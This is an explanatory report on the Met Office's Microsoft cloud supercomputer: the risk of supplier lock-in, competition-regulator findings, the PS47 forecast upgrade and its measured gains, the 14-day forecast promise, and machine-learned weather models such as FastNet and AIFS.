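The usual argument against the contract is that, over ten years, the Met Office may find it increasingly hard to do without Microsoft, its only supplier. Microsoft runs the machines, stores the archive and will provide the next supercomputer.

Part of the concern is that the Met Office may lose skills. Ewen, an engineer, said at a Met Office event that it is hard to let go of things "you are justifiably proud of", but that the work has grown so much that "you just can't do it all". This is a reasonable argument for using specialists. But people who have run a supercomputer are better at judging whether a supplier's price is fair and whether its explanation for a fault makes sense. By the time the contract ends in 2032, many of the staff who looked after the Crays may have moved on.

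The Met Office believes the long partnership "sustains institutional knowledge", because its own engineers work alongside Microsoft's. This is probably true while the contract lasts. Microsoft's employees will hold some of the knowledge, though, and the Met Office would lose that part if it changed supplier.

The Met Office will keep the skills most specific to weather, because it still develops its forecasting programs and has to adapt them to each new machine. The US weather service was able to choose Google as a replacement and plan to finish moving in 17 months, even though a contractor owns its supercomputers. This offers some reassurance, but it is too early to know whether the move will go well.

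### How hard would it be to leave?

If the Met Office left Microsoft, it would probably find its forecasting programs easier to move than the Azure tools around them, such as the monitoring and archive software, would be to replace. The programs run on a conventional supercomputer, and the Met Office has moved them many times. Using more of the Azure tools would let it benefit more from being in the cloud, but would also leave it with more to rebuild if it left.

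The archive is the largest obstacle to leaving Microsoft. The old archive took years to copy, and the new one can hold about 11 times as much. If all four exabytes were full, copying the data out at 100 gigabits a second would take about ten years. The Met Office could use a faster connection, leave old data with Microsoft, or delete some of it, but it would have to start planning well before 2032.

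Cloud companies have often charged customers egress fees for taking data out. Even at a hypothetical price of a penny a gigabyte, removing four exabytes would cost £40 million. The Met Office may have negotiated better terms, but there seems to be no public account of its contract's exit terms.

A purchase much smaller than the supercomputer contract shows how dependence can limit choice. In February 2026 the Met Office announced a one-year renewal of its general Microsoft support, worth about £232,000 before VAT, in *Microsoft Unified Support (2026)* (2026). It awarded the renewal without a competition because only Microsoft could supply the support. If the same reasoning applies to the archive in 2032, the Met Office will be in a weak position.

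Until the fixed price expires, Microsoft can't raise its charges each year once the Met Office relies on the service, as an ordinary cloud supplier might. The contract also lets the Met Office check the second machine against the market. Neither protection is much of a guide to the price of a third machine, because by then the fixed price will have expired and the archive will be at its largest.

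### What has the competition regulator found?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, has been worried about similar problems across the cloud market. It opened an investigation in October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025, less than three months after the Met Office's switch.

The CMA found that Microsoft and Amazon each had significant market power, with up to 40 per cent of UK customers' cloud spending. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition* (2026), egress fees and technical differences between clouds made it difficult to switch supplier or use more than one, which also made it harder for customers to keep their systems running if one supplier failed. The CMA also objected to Microsoft's software licensing. Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much more for some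 of its software than it charged customers using it on Azure, which put the rival clouds at a disadvantage.

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status would allow the regulator to set legally binding rules for how they behave. Both companies objected, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*.

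In March 2026 the CMA chose a milder approach, accepting promises from Microsoft and Amazon to reduce egress fees and make their clouds work together better. The promises are non-binding (Tech Policy Press, *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation*). The CMA also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, including the licensing problem, where it had seen no material progress.

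When the CMA reviewed the promises on 16 October, AWS and Microsoft had both dropped their fees for customers moving data to another provider and had begun to connect their data centres directly to those of rivals (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*, 2026). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across different clouds and to move systems between them. It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about login systems and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running software on many computers (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

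Also on 16 October, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, including Windows, Office, databases and server software. Microsoft disagreed, saying its products were open and worked with other companies' products. The regulator published the responses to its proposal on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

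These findings are only partly relevant to the Met Office. The CMA studied the general cloud market, whereas the Met Office held a competition for a dedicated supercomputer, so the findings do not show that it paid too much. They matter more for the archive and the Azure services around the supercomputer, where the Met Office is more like an ordinary cloud customer.

Microsoft's new promises on switching may be of limited use to the Met Office. Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days while a customer switches. To move a full four-exabyte archive in 180 days, the Met Office would need to send about two terabits a second continuously, 20 times the speed of a 100-gigabit connection. It is also unclear whether a general promise to UK customers covers a contract as unusual as this one.

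### Can the United States reach the data or stop the service?

Computer Weekly reports that all of the Met Office's operational data centres are understood to be in the UK. The data are therefore stored under British jurisdiction. But Microsoft is an American company and has to obey American law wherever its computers are.

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid warrant or court order can require a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are in another country. In principle, an order could therefore cover files stored in southern England, though the provider could challenge it in court.

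This would hardly matter for most of the Met Office's data, such as temperature and rainfall measurements, which weather services routinely exchange. However, the Met Office also works for the armed forces, and a request for a detailed forecast for one remote place on one night could reveal a military plan. There seems to be no public account of how much of this work, if any, goes through Microsoft's machines. The Met Office could encrypt stored files and keep the keys itself, so that Microsoft could hand over only scrambled data. This is harder to do while a forecast is running, because the processors normally need unencrypted data.

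Losing the service would be far more serious than losing the secrecy of the data. The US government can use sanctions to stop American companies from dealing with particular foreign customers, and it controls exports of some advanced technology. It is very unlikely to cut off a close ally's weather service, and doing so would also harm American airlines flying to Britain. But keeping the machines in the UK would not prevent a cutoff, because Microsoft's staff and software keep them running. The Met Office might win damages in a British court, but it could not quickly replace the supercomputer.

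Microsoft offers what it calls sovereign cloud services, whose connections to its wider cloud range from full to none. A fully disconnected system could keep working if a fault or a political decision cut off access to Microsoft's network abroad. It would still need repairs and updates, and the Met Office would lose some of the Azure connections that it says make the new service better. Neither organisation reports which of these options, if any, the Met Office uses.

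The Met Office's best protection is that it controls its own forecasting programs, so it could take them to another supplier. Finding a large enough machine and adapting the programs to it could take months or years. In the meantime, the UK could use global forecasts from ECMWF, of which it is a member. These would give forecasters a good picture of an approaching storm, but they would not replace the Met Office's hourly forecasts on a 1.5 km grid.

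The Met Office also depended on American companies before 2025. Its supercomputers came from Cray, and its archive relied on Oracle and IBM. But the machines were in its own buildings, and its own staff operated them. If a supplier had withdrawn, the Met Office would have kept producing forecasts until something broke that its staff could not fix.

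## Have the forecasts improved?

The Met Office has made one major upgrade to its forecasting models since it moved to Microsoft's supercomputer. Shortly before the upgrade went live in early 2026, the Met Office expected it to improve the scores of its global forecasts by an average of 1 or 2 per cent. Most of this gain seems to come from better science and new observations, which the old machines could probably have handled. The new computer's own contribution shows most clearly in the global ensemble, which now runs to ten days instead of seven.

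### What can extra computing power buy?

The contract required the first machine to produce six times the volume of forecasts that the old Crays could. The Met Office can use this extra capacity for a finer grid, more ensemble members, longer forecasts or more detailed physics. The table shows how large each change could be if it used all the extra capacity.

| Use of the extra power | How the cost grows | What six times the power would buy |
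|---|---|---|
| Finer grid | With the cube of the refinement | Global grid spacing of 5.5 km instead of 10 km |
| More ensemble members | In proportion to the number | 108 UK members instead of 18 |
| Longer forecasts | In proportion to the length | 42 days instead of seven |
| More detailed physics | Depends on the change | No general answer |

Refining the grid takes the most extra computing of these, because halving the spacing requires about eight times as much. Six times the computing power would make the grid only 1.8 times finer (the cube root of six), taking the UK model from 1.5 km to about 0.8 km. A finer grid helps most where the weather depends on small features, such as a narrow valley that fills with fog.

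More ensemble members make the probabilities more reliable. If the true chance of rain is one in three, an estimate from 18 independent members will typically be wrong by about 11 percentage points. With 108 members, the typical error falls to between four and five points. These figures describe an ideal case, because real members are not fully independent: they share a model and therefore some of its errors.

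Longer forecasts need comparatively little extra computing power, but a daily forecast for six weeks ahead would be almost useless because small errors would overwhelm it long before then. Better physics can require a little more computation or a lot, depending on how many extra quantities the model has to calculate at each point.

Scientists also need computing power to test a new model before anyone relies on it. A bigger machine lets them test more versions of the model against more past weather, so some of its benefit may appear only years later.

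### Why did the Met Office wait?

In its account of the first year, the Met Office said it put stability ahead of "immediate leaps in modelling complexity". This was sensible, because changing the computer and the models together would have made it hard for staff to tell which had caused a bad forecast.

The Met Office upgraded its model about eight months after moving to the cloud service, a similar gap to last time. According to its *Joint WMO Technical Progress Report*, forecasting moved to the Cray XC40s on 25 August 2015, and the next model upgrade followed on 15 March 2016, almost seven months later.

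The wait before the move was unusually long. The previous major science upgrade, Parallel Suite 45, was more than three years old by January 2026. The Met Office numbers these suites in order, and the move to the Crays in 2015 was number 36, so the suites from then up to number 45 arrived less than ten months apart on average. Because Microsoft's machine was delayed, several years of research had not yet gone into use.

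### What changed in early 2026?

The new upgrade is Parallel Suite 47, named for the Met Office's practice of running a new set of models alongside the current one before replacing it. In *Changes & Updates*, the Met Office scheduled the replacement for 21 January, and Meteorological Technology International reported the public announcement on 9 February. The Met Office has since given February as the launch date, so either the switch was delayed or the Met Office is counting from the announcement.

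The biggest change to the UK model is in how it represents clouds. Its new scheme, CASIM, calculates how cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow form and affect one another. CASIM tracks the number of water droplets at each point as well as their total mass, whereas a simpler scheme might track only the mass. The number matters because the same amount of water can form a few large drops, which fall as rain, or many tiny ones, which stay in the air as cloud or fog. A second new scheme allows a grid box to contain two kinds of air, such as moist air below and drier air above, so that cloud fills only part of the box.

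The Met Office changed almost every part of the global model's physics. One change, the "fountain buster", improves how the model tracks what the wind carries when it converges on a very small area. The Met Office's *Parallel Suite 47 (PS47) overview* reports a reduction in unrealistic "spikes" of rain, and the fountain buster is probably one reason for it. The global model also became good enough at predicting the strength of tropical cyclones that the Met Office retired a separate cyclone model it had introduced as a stopgap in the previous upgrade.

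The models now use more observations from aircraft. Aircraft regularly answer air traffic control radar through a system called Mode-S, and scientists can work out wind and temperature from the replies. The Met Office added a new worldwide source of these readings, along with European temperature readings. The new data improved forecasts in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, especially up to three days ahead. According to the Met Office's *Model Upgrade Highlights PS47* (2025), the new source is particularly useful in remote areas, where there are few other measurements.

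The global ensemble's longer range gives forecasters three more days of warning about possible storms. The ensemble's members should differ from one another by about as much as the forecast is usually wrong. If they differ less, the forecast looks too certain. In tests, the new physics made the members slightly more alike, so the Met Office retuned the small random changes that push them apart. This restored only some of the lost variation.

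The Met Office's *New scientific model upgrade is a major step forward* claims that the upgrade gives UK forecasts more realistic rain, more accurate cloud and fog, and better winter temperatures. Airports need to know the height of the cloud base, and councils need to know whether to grit the roads. In the Met Office's announcement, its science director, Simon Vosper, called the upgrade "the biggest positive step in our forecasting systems for many years".

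### How large is the measured gain?

To test an upgrade, scientists can run the old and new models for the same dates and compare both with the observed weather. Using the same dates means that a month of easily predicted weather can't make the new model look better than it is. The Met Office tested this upgrade over several seasons and expected average improvements of 1 per cent for its single global forecast and 2 per cent for the ensemble.

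The Met Office measures the accuracy of the single forecast with the root mean square error. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. A 1 per cent improvement would reduce a typical temperature error of 2°C by 0.02°C.

An ensemble needs a different measure, because it gives a range of answers. The Met Office uses the continuous ranked probability score, which for a simple ensemble is:

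score = average distance of the members from the observation − half the average distance between members

A lower score is better. Suppose the temperature is 10°C and an ensemble has two members, at 9°C and 11°C, so each is one degree out. The average distance between members, counting every pairing and including each member with itself, is also one degree. Half of that is subtracted from the average error, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both members were at 11°C, the average error would be the same, but the score would be 1 because the ensemble showed no uncertainty about a wrong forecast.

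A 2 per cent gain is small for any one forecast but respectable by the standards of the field. The Met Office's earlier target for its global ensemble was a 1 per cent gain over three years, though that target covered 12 measures that may differ from those used here, and the upgrade contained more than three years' worth of new science.

In the Met Office's tests of its UK models, forecasts of temperature, cloud cover, cloud base and wind improved. Rain forecasts scored slightly worse on the main probability measure but better on measures that compare patterns over an area. The Met Office gave no overall percentage improvement for these models.

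Such a split usually arises because many scores penalise a forecast twice for putting a shower in slightly the wrong place, once where it predicted rain that didn't fall and once where it missed rain that did. A vague forecast of light rain everywhere can score better, although it is less useful for understanding the weather. The pattern measures compare how much of each area is wet. If a model correctly predicts rain over a fifth of Devon but puts it in the wrong fifth, it can get full marks for Devon as a whole and very poor marks town by town. The Met Office's description of the new rain maps as less "blobby" fits this explanation.

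Some forecasts got worse. The UK model was already too cold in summer, and the upgrade made this slightly worse. The UK ensemble's visibility forecasts improved for the first part of the forecast period but got worse after that, though mostly in good visibility, which matters less to users. Wind errors near the surface increased in the tropics. An earlier study of the new global model, *Assessment of the Met Office Global Coupled model version 5 (GC5) configurations*, also found that using it with the UK ensemble made summer forecasts of wind and cloud less accurate, but the Met Office also changed the UK model before the launch.

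The Met Office also asked its forecasters, who preferred the new version overall but differed over the details. *Recent model upgrades at the UK Met Office* (Woodhams, 2026), a talk by a Met Office scientist, drew on both the scores and the forecasters' views. Those views are useful because a forecaster may notice that a fog bank has the wrong shape even when the average score looks fine.

The Met Office warned that data from the global model would arrive 10 to 20 minutes later than before because of changes to how it processes the output. However, its combined forecast for the second week now arrives about four hours earlier.

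### Has everyday accuracy improved?

The Met Office regularly checks its forecasts against observations at about 120 places around the UK. It counts a forecast temperature as accurate if it is within 2°C of the observed one, a wind speed if it is within five knots and a wind direction if it is within 22.5 degrees. The table gives the percentage of accurate forecasts one and five days ahead, from the Met Office's reviews of summer 2025, autumn 2025, winter 2025–26 and spring 2026.

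| Season | Highest temperature | Lowest temperature | Wind speed | Wind direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summer 2025 | 93 / 73 | 89 / 70 | 93 / 84 | 88 / 57 |
| Autumn 2025 | 96 / 87 | 85 / 61 | 89 / 77 | 73 / 51 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 96 / 74 | 83 / 58 | 89 / 76 | 73 / 49 |
| Spring 2026 | 95 / 77 | 86 / 59 | 90 / 81 | 89 / 63 |

All four seasons came after the move to the new machine, but only spring 2026 came entirely after the upgrade. One-day forecasts of wind direction were 89 per cent accurate in spring, about the same as the 88 per cent in summer 2025, when the new machine was still running the old science. The rise from 73 per cent in winter may therefore not be due to the upgrade. Five-day forecasts of the highest temperature were ten percentage points better in autumn, before the upgrade, than in spring.

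The seasons differ too much for a fair comparison. According to the Met Office, summer is usually the hardest season for its forecasters, partly because thunderstorms are small and their locations are hard to predict. Comparing spring 2026 with spring 2025 would be fairer, but the Met Office's review of spring 2025 contains no accuracy percentages. There also seem to be no published figures for summer or autumn 2026.

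Even with those figures, a gain of this size would be hard to see. If 77 per cent of temperature forecasts are within 2°C and the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, reducing every error by 2 per cent would raise that share to only about 78 per cent. The five-day figure for the highest temperature varied by 14 percentage points over the year, so changes in the weather would easily hide the improvement. The side-by-side tests are much better evidence, although the Met Office ran them itself.

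### How much is due to the new computer?

Lord Vallance, the science minister, said the new supercomputer had "allowed more accurate forecasting, particularly for cloud and fog". In its technical explanation, the Met Office gives the computer a smaller role, attributing the cloud and fog improvement to the new cloud scheme and to visibility observations that it had started using again after better quality checks.

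The old Crays could probably have run much of this. Scientists at several organisations had already tested the new UK physics by 2024, before the Met Office's researchers began using Microsoft's machine that December. The Crays could probably also have used the extra aircraft readings, since the Met Office says they were already processing more than 50 billion observations a day. The Met Office's *Parallel Suite 43 release notes* describe a similar upgrade on the Crays, with new satellite data and a better way of representing uncertainty in the global ensemble.

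Forecasts can also improve without any change to the main models. In 2024 the Met Office changed how it combines the results of different models for its website and app. It said this made the forecasts more precise and up to date.

The longer global ensemble is stronger evidence that the computer helped. Running every member for ten days instead of seven takes about 43 per cent more computing, and the Crays were already 80 to 90 per cent full, so the Met Office would probably have had to cut something else to run the longer forecasts on them. CASIM also needs extra computing because it tracks more quantities at every point, but there seems to be no public figure for how much.

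The upgrade does not appear to have made the grid finer, and the Met Office did not announce more ensemble members. It still expects better resolution in "the coming years". A good test of the computer's contribution would be to run forecasts with the same new science twice, once within the Crays' capacity and once using the new machine's full capacity. The Met Office doesn't seem to have published such a test.

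The project may have slowed progress for a while, since the Met Office paused model upgrades to prepare for the move. Some of the improvement in early 2026 would probably have reached the public sooner if Microsoft had delivered on time or the Met Office had kept upgrading the models on its old machines.

### What happened to the 14-day promise?

When the new supercomputer took over in May 2025, Charles Ewen made a much bolder prediction in the Met Office's account of the switch, saying the machine would "in the near future" produce 14-day forecasts about as accurate as those then made for "seven, eight, nine days". Highfield wrote more cautiously that it "offers the prospect" of routine, detailed 14-day forecasts.

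Ewen promised five to seven more days of useful forecasting. Satterfield (2018), in *The BBC's New 14 day Weather Forecasts Are Bollocks*, cites an estimate that reliable forecasts gain about one day per decade. At that rate, Ewen's improvement would take 50 to 70 years. The estimate is rough and comes from a blog post attacking the BBC's hourly two-week forecasts, but Ewen's prediction would still require far faster progress.

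Accurate forecasts are hard to extend because errors grow as the forecast goes on, and six times the computing power does not make the observations six times better. If small errors double every two days, the Met Office would have to cut the errors in its starting state to less than a fifth of their present size to make day 14 as accurate as day nine is now. To make it as accurate as day seven is now, the Met Office would have to cut them to about an eleventh, even with a perfect model.

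Even this calculation is optimistic, because errors in small features such as individual thunderstorms double much faster and then spread to larger weather systems. Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about two weeks, though some patterns are predictable for longer. Near that limit, a forecast can still usefully give the chance of a cold or wet spell, but it can't reliably predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

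The Met Office now offers 14-day forecasts to everyone on its website and app, after testing them with some users. According to the Met Office's guide to the app, updated in October 2026, the forecasts give hourly details for the first ten days. For days 11 to 14, they give a daily outlook for temperature, rain and wind, with a range of possible outcomes and a level of certainty. This is a sensible way to present such an uncertain forecast, but much less detailed than the app's forecast for day seven.

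Some of the work behind the second week of the forecast is in how the Met Office describes a whole day. It now estimates how much of the day will be wet before working out the chance of rain, so that one brief shower does not make the whole day look certain to be wet. It also gives a range for the typical wind speed over 24 hours. These changes make the forecast easier to understand, but they do not make the weather more predictable.

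Statements in the guide also cast doubt on whether the new computer made the longer forecast possible. The Met Office writes that it had been able to produce longer-range forecasts "for some time", and it credits "an innovative new formula" with extending the hourly details to ten days.

It is also unclear which model supplies days 11 to 14, because the Met Office's global ensemble stops at day ten. The forecast for those days could come from the Met Office's separate seasonal forecasting system, which looks further ahead, or from ECMWF's main ensemble, which runs for 15 days according to ECMWF's *Section 2A.1.2.1 Medium Range Ensemble forecasts*. The Met Office's *How to use our 14-day weather forecasts* says that its forecasters consider ECMWF's results when they write their longer-range text forecasts. If the app also uses those results, part of its 14-day forecast comes from ECMWF's supercomputer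 in Bologna.

The Met Office has delivered a 14-day forecast, but there is no public evidence that it is as accurate as Ewen predicted. Users said in testing that it had helped them take action, but that doesn't show it was accurate. The seasonal reviews cover forecasts only up to day five. To check the prediction, the Met Office would need to publish the accuracy of its forecasts for days seven to nine in 2025 and for day 14 now, using the same measures. It still warns in its guide to the app that detailed prediction beyond seven days is difficult.

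### Has climate research gained more?

Climate scientists have reported some benefit but have not quantified it. Ségolène Berthou, who leads a team studying how the oceans and atmosphere affect each other, said in May 2025 that the model her team was preparing ran "faster and more smoothly" on the new machine. This lets the team simulate longer periods, which helps distinguish a lasting change in the climate from a few unusual years. Berthou also expected larger ensembles to give earlier warning of extreme weather.

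In March 2026 the Met Office upgraded its seasonal forecasting system, which estimates whether the coming months are likely to be warmer or wetter than usual. The Met Office says the new version has updated physics and better starting data. As with the weather forecasts, the changes it lists are scientific, and it has not yet used the extra computing power for a finer grid or more ensemble members.

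More computing can't fix every problem in a climate model. The study of the new global model found that a coarse version intended for long climate simulations was too cold, and scientists were still working on this. Simulating more centuries would give a more precise average temperature, but that average would still be too cold.

The next weather upgrade, Parallel Suite 48, will change the software that prepares observations for the UK model. The Met Office expects its next generation of models to be ready for everyday forecasting in 2027 or 2028. It hopes they will use greater computing power to represent finer detail and identify extreme weather sooner.

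## Will AI change what the Met Office needs from its supercomputer?

When the Met Office signed its contract with Microsoft in April 2021, it wanted a large CPU machine for physics-based forecasts. The next year, the researcher Ryan Keisler published a machine-learned weather model, which learns from past weather data instead of solving physical equations. It could produce a five-day global forecast in 0.8 seconds on a single GPU.

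In the slides for *Simulating weather and climate*, the Met Office's chief scientist, Belcher (2026), quotes both this figure and the 45,000 cores that the Met Office's own midnight forecast uses for two hours. Keisler's model had less to compute, because its grid points were about 110 km apart instead of 10 km and it therefore had over 100 times fewer columns of air, but the gap is enormous even allowing for that.

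The Met Office was slow to respond. It began working with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, in October 2023. Kirstine Dale, its chief AI officer, told AI Magazine (2026), "We realised the race had started and we had ground to make up." By the end of 2025, ECMWF and the US agency NOAA were both using machine-learned models routinely, but the Met Office was not. It is due to get its second Microsoft supercomputer within a few years, so it has to decide how much of its future work will still be physics-based modelling.

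### How a machine-learned model makes a forecast

*Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of FastNet, the Met Office and the Turing Institute's model. This version performed best on a grid with points about 104 km apart. At each point, the model takes in seven surface values, plus the temperature, humidity, wind and height at each of 13 pressure levels in the atmosphere.

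FastNet is a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It transfers the weather data to a coarser mesh that covers the globe evenly, passes information between the points of the mesh 16 times, and transfers the result back to the grid. Some links in the mesh join neighbouring points and others span long distances. The output is the expected change in the weather over the next six hours:

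weather in six hours = weather now + predicted change

The program then uses this result to forecast the next six hours. A seven-day forecast takes 28 such steps, compared with 2,016 for a physics-based model that moves forward five minutes at a time.

The weights come from training. Daub and colleagues trained the model on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, using data from 1980 to 2021 and keeping 2022 for testing. The software makes a six-hour forecast from a past date, compares it with what happened next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error. After many repetitions, it trains the model on several steps in a row, because an error in one step carries over into the next. The first stage took 2.25 days on eight GPUs and the second took 76 hours. If both used eight GPUs, the total was about 1,000 GPU-hours.

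GPUs suit this work because a neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and the calculations can run side by side. They suit a physics-based model less well because it has many different sections of code, such as those for clouds, sunlight and soil. But GPUs are needed mainly for training. Met Office staff told Highfield that a trained model can run on modest hardware, so the Met Office doesn't need a GPU supercomputer just to use FastNet.

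Machine-learned forecasts tend to blur fronts, storms and heavy showers because the models are trained on squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two villages, and nothing in the data shows which. A model that picks one village will have no error half the time and a squared error of 100 at each village the other half, an average of 50. A model that predicts 5 mm for both always has a squared error of 25, so training favours it, even though neither village will get 5 mm.

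### Why it still needs physics

ECMWF made ERA5 by combining past observations with its physics-based model, which fills gaps in the observations. FastNet therefore learned from that model's output as well as from measurements. FastNet also needs a starting state, which comes from the Unified Model in the Met Office's daily trial. NOAA likewise starts its machine-learned ensemble from its physics-based one, according to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*.

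In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, changing how it represents oceans, sea ice and snow, and therefore the analysis that starts each forecast. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made ECMWF's machine-learned forecasts worse. ECMWF had to retrain the models, adding five months of data from early versions of the new system. This helped, but errors in Arctic temperatures near the surface, measured against the new analysis, were still up to 30 per cent larger than before the upgrade. The problem was smaller when measured against real observations.

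Better physics can also produce better training data. ECMWF is working on a successor to ERA5 and expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027, according to its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). The Met Office can use its own models to produce more detailed data for the UK.

Events that are rare or absent in the training data are a harder problem for machine-learned models. Highfield's example is the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, which disrupted the climate. A physics-based model can calculate the effect of a volcanic haze it has never been tested on, because the equations for sunlight still apply, whereas a machine-learned model has few comparable cases to learn from.

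### What are ECMWF and NOAA getting from it?

ECMWF's machine-learned system, AIFS, has produced a single operational forecast since 25 February 2025 and an ensemble since 1 July that year. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors in the medium range, several days ahead, are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Its rain forecasts are about 10 per cent better, which is equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning.

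These are very large gains for weather forecasting. The Met Office expected its last big model upgrade to improve its global scores by 1 or 2 per cent. AIFS beat a physics-based system that ECMWF had upgraded in November 2024. That upgrade improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several per cent and was the upper-air ensemble's biggest single improvement since 2011.

The main weakness is in predicting extremes. AIFS is much better than the physics-based model at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go, but worse at predicting how strong it will be, usually making it too weak. Decisions about evacuating a town depend on both. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists other faults in the ensemble. Its clouds have less detail than its other output, tiny amounts of rain appear in deserts, and unrealistic patterns can develop over high ground beyond day ten. Its members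 also tend to differ too much from one another, so the forecast looks less certain than it should.

ECMWF is still extending the system. The version launched on 12 May 2026 also forecasts waves and snow cover, and ECMWF (2026) says it forecasts both better than the physics-based model. On 4 December ECMWF announced experimental machine-learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead, which Snell (2026) describes in *AIFS-SUBS*.

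NOAA launched its own machine-learned models in December 2025. The main one, AIGFS, is a version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast that NOAA trained further on its own data. A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3 per cent of the computing that the physics-based equivalent needs, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The 31-member ensemble uses 9 per cent of what its physics-based equivalent needs. At that rate, NOAA could run more than 340 machine-learned members with the computing that its physics-based ensemble uses.

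Like AIFS, AIGFS at first improved forecasts of tropical cyclones' tracks but worsened forecasts of their strength. NOAA updated it on 27 July 2026, and NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?* reports significantly better forecasts of both cyclone strength and rain. This suggests that the trouble with extremes comes at least partly from how developers have trained these models so far, and that better training can reduce it.

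NOAA also combines its machine-learned and physics-based ensembles into one with 62 members, and says the combination consistently beats either alone. This is the best operational evidence for using both methods. Some of the gain may come from having twice as many members, though. A fairer test would compare the combined ensemble with 62 machine-learned members, which would need far less computing power.

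### How good is FastNet?

Daub and colleagues compared FastNet with the Met Office's physics-based global model for all of 2022. FastNet had smaller errors for nearly every quantity they tested, up to seven days ahead. The exception was the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, about halfway up the atmosphere by weight, which the physics-based model predicted better for the first four days.

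The comparison favoured FastNet in some ways. Its forecasts started from ERA5, which uses observations that arrive too late for a live forecast. The researchers also checked each model against its own reference estimate of the weather, ERA5 for FastNet and the Met Office's analysis for the physics-based model. And they averaged everything onto a grid of 1.5 degrees, or about 165 km at the equator, which hides the fine detail that a 10 km model is designed to provide. The Met Office has more recently described FastNet's accuracy as "comparable" to the global model's, which seems about right.

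Researchers have since tried to reduce the blurring. *FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing what the training penalises made the forecasts more realistic with almost no loss of accuracy. The new method also penalises forecasts with too little variation at small scales, so a smooth average scores less well than before. In tests on Hurricane Ian and Storm Ciarán, it produced stronger and more accurate peak winds, according to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*. Two storms are too few to show how well the method works in general.

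The version of FastNet that would matter most to people in the UK is still experimental. In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) trained FastNet to produce a global forecast and a 1.5 km UK forecast together. For the UK, they trained it on three years of analyses from the Met Office's physics-based model. They tried three ways of measuring error during training. The most successful breaks each forecast map into features of different sizes and compares their strength and position with those in the real map.

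They then made forecasts throughout 2023 and checked them against 114 UK weather stations. The new method produced sharper rain. It did better than ordinary squared error when a forecast could be slightly out of place, especially for wind, but slightly worse when each forecast had to be right at an exact point. All three versions underestimated the heaviest rain, the kind that causes flash floods. They also give results only every six hours, which is too infrequent to show when a thunderstorm will arrive.

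Chappell and colleagues mostly compared versions of FastNet with one another, so their scores don't show whether any version beats the physics-based UK model. ECMWF's and NOAA's results don't show this either, because their operational models are global and much coarser. The Met Office could therefore use machine learning for its global forecasts well before it can use it for local ones, such as a forecast of the next day's showers in Devon.

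FastNet is not yet operational. The Met Office publishes a daily example from FastNet on its website, with a warning not to use it to make decisions. According to the Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*, staff are working to bring FastNet into the forecasting system so they can assess it in real time. The Met Office does not seem to have set a date for using it in public forecasts.

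### How much physics could AI replace?

Charles Ewen sees AI as one tool among many. In the Met Office's account of its first year in the cloud, he argued that progress comes from "aligning whole systems, not chasing isolated breakthroughs". The Met Office says it aims to combine machine learning with physics and its forecasters' judgement, and Belcher also predicts a mixture in his slides.

This caution is sensible for an organisation that issues storm warnings, but it is also convenient for the Met Office, which has just spent years acquiring a very large supercomputer for physics-based forecasting. AIFS was already beating ECMWF's physics-based model on most measures in its first year, so caution is harmful if it delays better forecasts.

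A prototype that ECMWF described on 3 November 2026 is a stronger argument for replacement than the current scores. It needs neither ERA5 nor a physics-based starting state. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), researchers trained it only on observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. It works through the latest 30 hours of readings in six-hour blocks, then forecasts what the instruments will measure next. It can produce a forecast within minutes of new readings arriving, and could in principle do so every half hour.

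If this works well enough, it will remove the main technical reason for keeping physics in daily forecasting. ECMWF's system has not reached that point. The prototype uses only some of the available observations, its finer grid is about 30 km, and it has to cope with instruments that fail or change without warning. ECMWF calls the forecasts from its earlier experiments skilful, but its announcement is about getting the system to run in real time, which doesn't show that it forecasts better than AIFS.

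Even a complete success might free little of the Met Office's supercomputer. By Belcher's figures, preparing the starting state for the midnight forecast takes 10,000 cores for half an hour, and the forecast itself takes 45,000 cores for two hours, a total of 95,000 core-hours. Four such cycles would use 380,000 core-hours a day, out of about 43 million that the four machines provide. If these figures cover only the main global forecast, replacing it would save less than 1 per cent of the supercomputer's time.

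The rest goes on ensembles, UK forecasts, research, climate simulation and spare capacity for breakdowns. Ensembles are an obvious place to use AI, as NOAA's 9 per cent figure shows. Seasonal forecasts may be another. In a test Belcher describes, a machine-learned model from the Allen Institute for AI, started in early November, predicted winter conditions about as well as the Met Office's seasonal system and ran orders of magnitude faster.

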